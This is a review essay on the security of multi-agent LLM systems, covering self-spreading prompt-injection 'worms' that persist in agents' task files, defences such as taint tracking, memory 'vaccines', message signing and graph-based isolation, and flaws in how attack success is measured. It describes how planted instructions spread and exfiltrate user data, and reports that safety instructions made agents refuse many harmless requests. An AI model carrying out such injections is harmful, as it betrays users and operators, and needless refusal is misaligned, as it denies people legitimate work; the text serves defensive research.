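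A single agent with files, a calendar and an address book could leave much the same mess, but several agents usually mean more places to search, and some of those may belong to someone else. If the booking agent comes from an outside supplier, the assistant's operator may be unable to inspect its memory. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that undoing an attack becomes much harder than with a single agent once memory and topology are involved. It offers no measurement of this, but a simple calculation makes it plausible.

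### The odds of removing every copy

Suppose the planted text sits in 20 places, and the operator's cleaning works in each place 95% of the time, independently. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and on average one copy remains. With only three places, the same method would remove every copy 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of clearing all 20, the cleaning would have to work 99.7% of the time in each place.

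These odds depend on the number of places, so a single agent with 20 infected files has the same 36% chance. But a copy left in a lone agent's files can affect only that agent, while in a team it can spread back to agents that the operator has already cleaned. Some leftover copies do no harm because no agent reads them again, but one that an agent does read can start the spread again.

Cleaning everything twice raises the chance of success from 36% to 95%, if nothing spreads in between and the second pass doesn't miss the same copies as the first. The second condition often fails. For example, a search for the original wording will miss a reworded copy no matter how often the operator repeats the search.

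If copies do spread between passes, removing 95% of them each time reduces their number over time only when the remaining copies multiply less than 20-fold before the next pass. Copies that double every hour multiply 20-fold in about 4 hours and 20 minutes, so in a large system, cleaning once an hour would wipe them out, but cleaning once a day would not. The operator could instead stop all the agents during the cleaning, which prevents reinfection but also shuts down the service.

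### Instructions that return on a schedule

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied infections that survive in files. They attacked three open-source agent frameworks in isolated test environments and withheld the frameworks' names to give the developers time to respond. All three frameworks load saved files, including notes, memories and lists of pending tasks, into the model's input. The frameworks also check some of these files at regular intervals for work to do.

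The attack begins with a message in a channel that an agent reads. The agent writes the planted instructions, or its own version of them, into a task file. At the next scheduled check, the software loads the file, and the model treats the instructions as work it is supposed to do. The agent then posts them in a shared channel, where other agents read and save them. After the first message, neither the attacker nor any user has to do anything. An agent may act on the text hours or weeks after saving it, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time may never detect the connection.

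Zha and Wang also built a program that searches a framework's source code for storage locations whose contents end up in the model's input. It found 31 across the three frameworks, and the agents could write to all of them. Text from 26 of them enters the model's input in the same position as a user's request, and text from the other five enters as background instructions. Agents obeyed planted text more often when it was in the user-request position, although Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". It therefore makes sense for an operator who can't clean everything at once to start with the task lists.

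The infection passed along a chain of three agents in each framework, and along a chain that crossed from one framework to another. The agents complied every time on both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Zha and Wang don't give the number of trials. The results show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how reliably it would work.

Their most informative test for recovery switched off different permissions in one of the frameworks.

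| What the agents could do | Infection persisted | Infection spread |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The infection also persisted in an agent that could write files but not send messages. Such an agent is in effect a single agent, so persistence carries over from single-agent systems. A team adds a second way for the infection to come back. An agent can catch it again from another agent's message after the operator cleans its files, or reload it from its own files if the operator only cuts off its messages. The table records only whether each effect occurred, so it can't show how much longer an infection lasts in a team.

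### Blocking the way back in

A file that no agent reads can't influence one. Zha and Wang's defence relies on this, and controls what agents reread instead of trying to find and delete every copy. The software that runs the agents labels outside content as *tainted*, along with anything written by an agent that has read such content. It then enforces four rules:

- It refuses to load a tainted file into a model's input while the agent has permission to do anything risky, such as run commands, send email or message another agent.
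- Agents can never change the files that define their identity and basic policies.
- A note enters trusted long-term memory only if it fits a fixed format with no room for free-form instructions.
- An agent that has just read outside content loses its risky permissions until a person approves the action, a separate check clears the content, or the agent starts again with an empty context.

The label depends on where text came from, so rewording doesn't remove it. Zha and Wang prove that, under four conditions, planted content can't complete the cycle of being saved, reread and acted on in a risky way. The software must control every relevant read and action, labels must survive restarts, no model may clear a label by itself, and the system must start from files the operator knows are clean. The last condition makes the defence less useful for recovery, because an operator who installs it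 after an attack has no reliable labels for the existing files and would have to check or rebuild them first.

Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued but give no figures for completed tasks or delays.

The fourth rule could be a considerable burden on the travel assistant. The web reader reads outside content in almost every task, and its report to the orchestrator counts as a risky action, so it couldn't send the report until a person or a separate check had cleared it. It would be easy to build a check that lets through only a price, but much harder to build one that lets through a hotel's cancellation terms and never an instruction.

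### The price of suspicion

An easier approach is to make the agents more likely to reject suspicious instructions. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects security and cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager and an engineer that controls a robot. Once the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of the other five a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. The attack succeeded only if it spread through the team until an agent told the robot to mix the chemicals.

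The researchers compared four defences. Two were general safety instructions in every agent's prompt, and two were "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious request safely. The remembered requests had nothing to do with explosions. One asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. Each type of defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the instruction from spreading, for example by warning other agents.

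The researchers ran each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. To measure cooperation, they separately gave individual agents odd but harmless requests and counted how often the agents complied. The table shows averages across the models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
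| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions improved security but made agents much less cooperative, while the vaccines did not reduce cooperation on average. This is more encouraging than the paper's abstract, which says that the defences tend to reduce collaboration. The difference was largest with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both kinds of instruction and the passive vaccine prevented every explosion, but the instructions cut the share of harmless requests that agents accepted from 92% to 26% or lower, while the vaccine left it unchanged.

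The active vaccine prevented slightly more explosions than the safety instructions did, but the difference is within the margin of error. The effects also varied a lot between models. With GPT-4o mini, explosions happened in half of the runs with no defence and half of those with the passive vaccine, but in only 14% with the active vaccine. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety instructions seemed to make explosions more common, though with 36 runs per condition this could be chance.

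Accepting odd requests is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because an agent may sometimes be right to refuse one. Peigné and colleagues didn't measure how much laboratory work the teams got done.

These defences mostly contain an attack, and none of them repairs the agent that was compromised. In one run with the active vaccine, the first agent followed the malicious instruction, but the other agents refused to follow it and warned the rest. A vaccine, like an infection, works because the agent keeps consulting its memory. An operator who wipes an infected agent's memory therefore removes the vaccine too, and has to put it back before restarting the agent.

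### Four layers of checks

Other defences leave the agents as they are and add checks around them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested four of these on its six agents, which analyse financial documents:

- *Signed messages* carry a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to them.
- *Filters* at every agent check the format and length of messages and use a small classifier to look for instructions.
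- *Restricted tools* give each agent access only to the tools its role requires, enforced by software outside the model.
- *Anomaly detection* uses a separate monitoring agent to look for unusual patterns in who messages whom and about what.

An attack succeeded if it got an agent to do something outside its permitted role. The researchers tried each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three. The table's columns show where the attack entered or what it targeted.

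| Defence | User's input | Content from tools | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence did well in every column, which is a good reason to combine them. The filters had no effect on attacks through messages between agents, possibly because agents routinely send each other legitimate instructions and a planted one doesn't stand out. The paper's overall figure of 4.2% for all four defences looks slightly wrong, though this doesn't change the conclusion. Averaging over the 14 attacks reproduces the 31.2% without the defences but gives 3.2% with them.

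The result for signed messages is harder to accept. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but it can't show that the agent wasn't misled. If the web reader repeats the hotel's false claim in its report, it will sign that report like any other. The paper's explanation is that planted instructions can't forge a signature. That would stop an attacker from inserting their own message, but an honest agent could still pass on the attacker's text. The record of contributors could help, but only if the receiving agent can tell which contributors to distrust.

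The four defences together added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages. False alarms may be a bigger problem, since the filter's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of harmless 15-message jobs would have at least one message flagged. The paper doesn't measure how many legitimate jobs fail as a result.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

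In Peters-Gill and colleagues' earlier example of boundary laundering, the orchestrator pasted untrusted text into its request to the next agent. Their defence, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the next agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model never sees. The software tracks where every value came from and keeps anything a tool returned out of the instruction, so the defence doesn't need to recognise malicious text.

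In the travel assistant, the orchestrator would tell the email agent to send the attached text to the colleague, and pass the web reader's summary separately. The email agent would still send the summary, including its false claim about a verification desk. But that claim couldn't lead the agent to add a second email, because the agent would have fixed its plan without reading the summary.

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack on the benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, where separate CaMeL protection for each agent had let 0.2% succeed. The benchmark has 949 attacks for each of five models, so this improvement rests on only about nine attacks, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But all of them used boundary laundering, the gap that multi-CaMeL should close.

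GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues do not conclude that it is immune, because the attacks may be too weak. They point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

Most of the loss in performance comes from protecting the individual agents. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, this protection lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and tracking data between agents lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and about 0.9 points. Agents mostly failed because they had to plan before seeing any data. For example, if a hotel's page says that guests must choose between two room types, a protected assistant can't ask the customer which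 one they want unless its plan already allowed for the question.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. It rules out new actions, but untrusted data can still affect which planned actions an agent takes. The current software may also miss some indirect ways that data influences an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave systems with shared memory for future work, so they haven't shown that the method can handle planted rules that agents have already saved there.

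### Cutting off compromised agents

If prevention fails, an operator can try to isolate the agents the attack has reached. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this. After each round of conversation, the system represents the team as a graph, with the agents as points and their messages as links. A neural network trained on examples of attacks estimates which agents are compromised from what the agents wrote and who wrote to whom. The system blocks those agents' outgoing messages in the next round.

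Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that gave malicious or wrong answers. In a star network of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share started at 29%. After three more rounds, it was 49% without G-Safeguard and still 29% with it. With DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 25% to 74% without G-Safeguard and to 29% with it. In both cases, G-Safeguard stopped most of the spread but didn't repair the agents that were already giving bad answers.

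The system learned from teams of eight agents but also worked in much larger ones. In groups of 20 to 80 agents, 23% to 51% of agents were giving bad answers after three rounds without the system, compared with 0% to 12% with it.

G-Safeguard sometimes made matters worse. When the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of bad answers was higher with G-Safeguard in all four topologies tested, ranging from 24% to 29% with it and from 17% to 26% without it. This may be because it cut off honest agents whose messages would have corrected the others. In a test with agents in different roles, it identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy, which still leaves room for such mistakes.

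Blocking an agent's messages to other agents also leaves it with access to its tools, files and passwords. A compromised email agent that G-Safeguard had isolated could keep sending itineraries to the attacker until the operator revoked that access. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker, some agents are already compromised.

### What the defences depend on

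All of these defences need something that the attacker can't reach.

| Defence | What it must see | What it must be able to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Control of rereading | Every write, every load into a model's input and every risky action | The labels, the starting files and whatever clears a label |
| Instructions and vaccines | Only what each agent reads | Each agent's judgement |
| Four layers of checks | All messages and tool calls | Signing keys, the classifier, access settings and the monitoring agent |
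| Multi-CaMeL | The origin of every value | The user's request, the tool descriptions and the tracking software |
| G-Safeguard | The text, sender and recipient of every message | The trained network and the software that delivers messages |

An operator who runs the whole system can provide most of this. Doing so is much harder when agents belong to different companies, because each company may be unwilling to show the others all its messages or files. An attacker who controls the message router or the store of labels could also switch off any defence that relies on the compromised component.

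The experiments provide little evidence about attackers who study a defence and then try to get around it. Peigné and colleagues used 12 fixed malicious prompts. In the six-agent study, the attacks were refined against the agents' safety prompts but not against the four added defences. The study cites a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. Zha and Wang tested their defence only on attacks they had already built, and Wang and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to fool the network by writing like honest agents.

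Adaptive attackers are probably a greater threat to vaccines, classifiers and G-Safeguard than to multi-CaMeL or control of rereading. A better-worded message might fool a model that judges whether text is malicious, but it doesn't affect a rule that depends only on where the text came from. To get past such a rule, the attacker would have to find a path that the software doesn't track. That is harder, though boundary laundering shows that such paths exist.

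### Testing recovery

None of these experiments measured how well an operator could restore an infected system. To test this, researchers would let an infection run for some time, remove its source, clean the system and restart the agents. They would then watch for the planted behaviour until every scheduled task had run, and record how long the cleaning took and how much legitimate work it destroyed. Running the same test on one agent with the same files and tools would show how much harder a team is to clean.

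Yang and colleagues identify recovery as a key challenge for defences. They list it among the five things a defence should specify, along with the attack path it targets, what it observes, how it intervenes and which components it trusts. Jing and colleagues say that work on repairing persistent memory and files is less systematic than work on attacks that arrive through users or outside content. They call for benchmarks that test whether a system can recover after an attack has reached its shared memory.

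## How often the comparison with a single agent has been made

The missing test of recovery is part of a wider gap. Yang and colleagues audited the comparisons made in the 44 works in their collection that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirty-nine compared at least two conditions, but few made the comparison that would show what interaction between agents adds.

Of the 44 papers, 21 studied a failure that a single agent could also suffer. A single-agent baseline would show whether using several agents left the failure unchanged or made it worse, but only six of the 21 included one. The other 15 tested the attack only on multi-agent systems or compared one multi-agent design with another, so they can't show whether the operator would have been safer with one agent.

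Thirty-six works studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, such as collusion. Studying these failures requires varying the relation between the agents, which 12 of the works did. One of the 12, MESA, removes or masks individual communication links. The other 24 works used a different control or had no clear comparison of this kind.

The two groups add up to 57, so at least 13 works belong to both, probably because many of these works are benchmarks that bundle several attacks. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of attack. One is an instruction planted in a tool's output, which a single agent can obey, and another is collusion between a pair of agents, which a single agent cannot carry out. Such a benchmark needs both kinds of comparison.

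The six works with a single-agent baseline include the studies by Arora and colleagues and by El Yagoubi and colleagues. These two give the survey claim only mixed support, since their multi-agent teams did better than the single agent in some comparisons and worse in others. The other four are a security analysis of OpenClaw by Jamshidi and colleagues, an audit by Liu and colleagues of the software that runs agents, an attack by Qu and colleagues on agent teams that write code, and MAC-Bench, a compliance test by Zhao and colleagues.

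The count of six does not cover the whole field. Yang and colleagues' table lists eight works with a matched single-agent comparison and 15 that vary a relation, but their text gives six and 12. They don't explain the difference, but they may count a comparison in the text only when it suits the effect the work studied. The 44 also exclude *Architecture Matters*, which compared one agent with 12 team designs.

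Other researchers would often struggle to add the missing baseline, because only 18 of the 44 works state exactly how many agents they used, and 12 give no information about the model.

In 42 of the audited works, the set of agents was fixed in advance. In the other two, agents could create new agents, within limits and under a single administrator. These works therefore provide very little evidence about open systems, where the travel assistant might bring in a supplier's booking agent halfway through a job and have to cut off its access later.

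### Ten runs, six success rates

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate of their own, but they don't all count the same thing. To see how much this matters, suppose researchers run the travel assistant ten times with the hostile hotel page. The assistant's four agents exchange eight messages per run. In one run, the web reader refuses to continue. In six others, it repeats the planted instruction in its report. In four of those six, the orchestrator turns the report into a task for the email agent, and in two of those four, the email agent sends the itinerary to the attacker.

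| What the researchers count | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which no agent refused | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Runs in which at least one agent passed on or obeyed the instruction | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Tasks that the email agent carried out after receiving them | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Agents that passed on or obeyed the instruction | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Runs in which the attacker received the itinerary | 2 | 10 | 20% |
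| Messages between agents that contained the instruction | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |

All six rates are accurate. Suppose a single agent with the same tools sends the itinerary in three of ten runs, or 30%. The team looks twice as vulnerable if the researchers use the second row, equally vulnerable if they use the fourth, and safer than the single agent if they use the fifth. Only the fifth row counts the same event for both systems, and the difference there is one run.

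Published rates vary in the same way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 8,648 successful attacks on single agents. That is 3.2% of their 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted for judging. Kavathekar and colleagues counted collusion as successful only if both agents finished their part, which lowered the rate because often only one did.

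Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers put the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" success rate, and say which event they counted. That would at least stop readers from ranking a 60% rate in one paper above a 20% rate in another when both could describe the same ten runs.

### More agents, but also different software

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) made one of the first direct comparisons in *Evil Geniuses*. They rewrote the instructions that describe a system's overall purpose so that its agents would answer harmful requests, and tried this on single models and three multi-agent programs. They scored every response on whether the system refused, whether the answer was partly harmful, and whether it described the harmful behaviour in full.

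| System | Agents | Not refused | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 89% | 42% | 15% |
| CAMEL with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 | 5 | 99% | 47% | 32% |
| ChatDev with GPT-3.5 | 7 | 99% | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61% | 31% | 21% |
| ChatDev with GPT-4 | 7 | 88% | 43% | 39% |

Tian and colleagues concluded that harmful behaviour increases with the number of agents. The results in the last column fit that conclusion, but those in the middle column don't quite, because the two-agent system scored below GPT-3.5 alone.

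The larger problem is that more than the number of agents changed. CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev are different programs with their own roles and prompts, and the researchers adapted the attack to each. MetaGPT and ChatDev simulate software companies, and ChatDev's agents produce programs and documents, so their answers may be more detailed whatever the request. A detailed answer is more likely to count as fully harmful.

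The single agents also had five steps in which to produce a harmful answer, while the groups had ten. If each step were an independent chance, a system that gave a fully harmful answer to 15% of requests within five steps would do so for 28% within ten, which is almost exactly CAMEL's result. Independence is a crude assumption, because a model that has refused once will often refuse again, and the calculation doesn't account for ChatDev's 40%. Even so, extra steps alone could produce much of the apparent effect of a second agent.

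Another test in the paper was better controlled. The researchers used ChatDev throughout and corrupted the instructions of one agent at a time. The system didn't refuse in 81% of cases when they corrupted the chief product officer, 75% for the chief executive, 7% for the programmer and 0% for the reviewer. The choice of agent clearly mattered, perhaps because ChatDev's agents work in a fixed order and the later ones never get a turn if the earlier ones refuse. This is good evidence about positions within a team, but the test doesn't compare the team with a single agent.

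GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and developers have since trained models to resist the style of jailbreak the attack used.

### Two robots controlled by one model

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) includes both single-agent and multi-agent runs, but very few of each. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to control simulated kitchen robots whose job was to put food in the fridge. In what one robot, Alice, could see, they planted a false notice that a mug and an egg were contaminated, with an instruction to break them.

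The second robot, Bob, had no such notice in view, but it carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When the researchers planted the notice in Bob's view instead, Alice never carried out any of the attacker's actions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the direction made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five affected runs out of ten were all ones with the notice in Alice's view.

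This happens because the software, by default, sends both robots' observations to the model in one request, and the model writes Alice's action before Bob's. Nagaraja and colleagues think that a notice in Alice's view can therefore influence Bob's action, while one in Bob's view comes too late to influence Alice's. They call this contamination between agents. But one model that reads both robots' observations and controls both robots is closer to a single agent than to a team, so much of the effect is ordinary prompt injection.

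The researchers then gave each robot its own request to the model, which made the system more like a real team. Bob joined in the breaking in none of five runs, compared with three of five in a new batch with a shared request. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because if the two setups were equally risky, all three affected runs would fall in the shared batch one time in twelve. The evidence looks much stronger with the earlier batch added, at eight of ten compared with none of five, provided the conditions were the same. Separate requests didn't protect Bob completely. After 11 other texts had failed to get Bob to break anything, a twelfth reached it through the robots' shared memory and succeeded in one run of five.

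The study provides much weaker evidence on whether two robots are riskier than one. Its attack success rate is the share of target objects broken, with two objects in each run. A single robot that saw the notice broke 7 of 10. Two robots with a shared request broke 8 of 10 in one batch and 9 of 10 in another, and two robots with separate requests broke 5 of 10. Differences of one or two objects are too small to support a conclusion. The pair could also take twice as many actions, because every robot got one action in each of the 30 steps. The study tested only one model in one simulated kitchen, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

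### The orchestrator as a single point of failure

Kavathekar and colleagues argue twice that the orchestrator is a dangerous agent for an attacker to control because it directs all the others, calling it a "single point of failure". The danger seems obvious from the design, but their main results don't test it, since they include no attack in which the orchestrator is compromised and no single-agent baseline.

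Their results favour orchestrators, if anything. They ran ten models in several kinds of four-agent team and planted instructions in the tools' outputs. The attack succeeded in 27.4% of cases on average in Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, and in 56.4% when agents took turns in a fixed order. The orchestrator may have kept the team to its original plan. These results concern an honest orchestrator, so they don't contradict the warning about a compromised one.

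Researchers could test the warning by giving the same malicious instructions to the orchestrator in some runs, to an ordinary member in others, and to a single agent as the baseline. The single agent is also a single point of failure, and a more complete one than the orchestrator, because there are no other agents to refuse its orders.

### How much depends on the model

The same benchmark shows that the choice of model can easily hide the effect of a design. Changing from fixed turns to an orchestrator roughly halved the average success rate of planted instructions. But within Magentic-One, the rate ranged from 4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 58% with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of that range may reflect differences in ability, since a weak model can try to carry out an attack and fail.

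The public competition tested only single agents and found a similarly wide range of attack success rates among stronger models. Its 464 participants tried to plant instructions in emails, code and web pages that the agents would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Some attacks succeeded against all 13 models, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference.

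The exact ratio may not be reliable, because participants chose which models to attack and a small number of skilled people probably had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues limited one source of bias by hiding the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. However, they switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models at the two extremes ran under different settings.

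Even if the true difference between the models is much smaller than 17-fold, it could hide an effect of architecture. Suppose that dividing a task among agents doubles the risk. A team running on Claude Opus 4.5 would then have a rate of 1%, and a single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have 8.5%, so the team would look more than eight times safer. A team can also look less safe because of its models. If its orchestrator uses an expensive model and its other agents use cheap ones, comparing it with a single agent on the expensive model partly measures the weakness of the cheap models.

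### An experiment that would settle a dispute

The hostile hotel page is a good test case, because Triedman and colleagues' results suggest that handoffs help such an attack and Cheng and Tsao's suggest that they stop it. A matched experiment would run the same model on the same bookings in three setups:

- the team, with its web reader, orchestrator, booking agent and email agent;
- one agent that works through the same stages with the same instructions, and remembers everything it has read;
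- one agent that does the same but starts each stage afresh, with only its own summary of the previous one.

At each stage, the software would give the single agent only the tools that the team member at that stage has. Otherwise the setups would differ in permissions as well as interaction. All three setups would start with the same customer request and web page and have the same total computing budget, including the computing used for the team's messages. Kim and colleagues matched prompts, tools and budgets in their tests of ordinary work, so such matching is feasible.

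The third setup separates two explanations that the usual comparison combines. If it sends the itinerary to the attacker as often as the team does, and the second setup rarely does, the damage comes from losing context, which can also happen when a single agent summarises its own work. If only the team sends it often, the email agent probably trusts requests from other agents too readily. If all three send it equally often, the team has a weakness that a single agent already has.

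A page tuned to attack the single agent will probably work less well against the team, and vice versa. Researchers could first test every setup on the same set of pages, chosen without trying them on any of the setups. They could then give attackers an equal number of tries to adapt the pages to each setup. An attack should count as successful if the itinerary reached the attacker's address, and researchers should check this in the mail server's log rather than rely on a model's judgment. They should also count how many harmless bookings each setup completes, because a setup that fails at ordinary tasks could otherwise appear safe.

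Five runs per setup would not be enough. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 runs of each setup. For a model that resists nearly all attacks, distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 runs of each.
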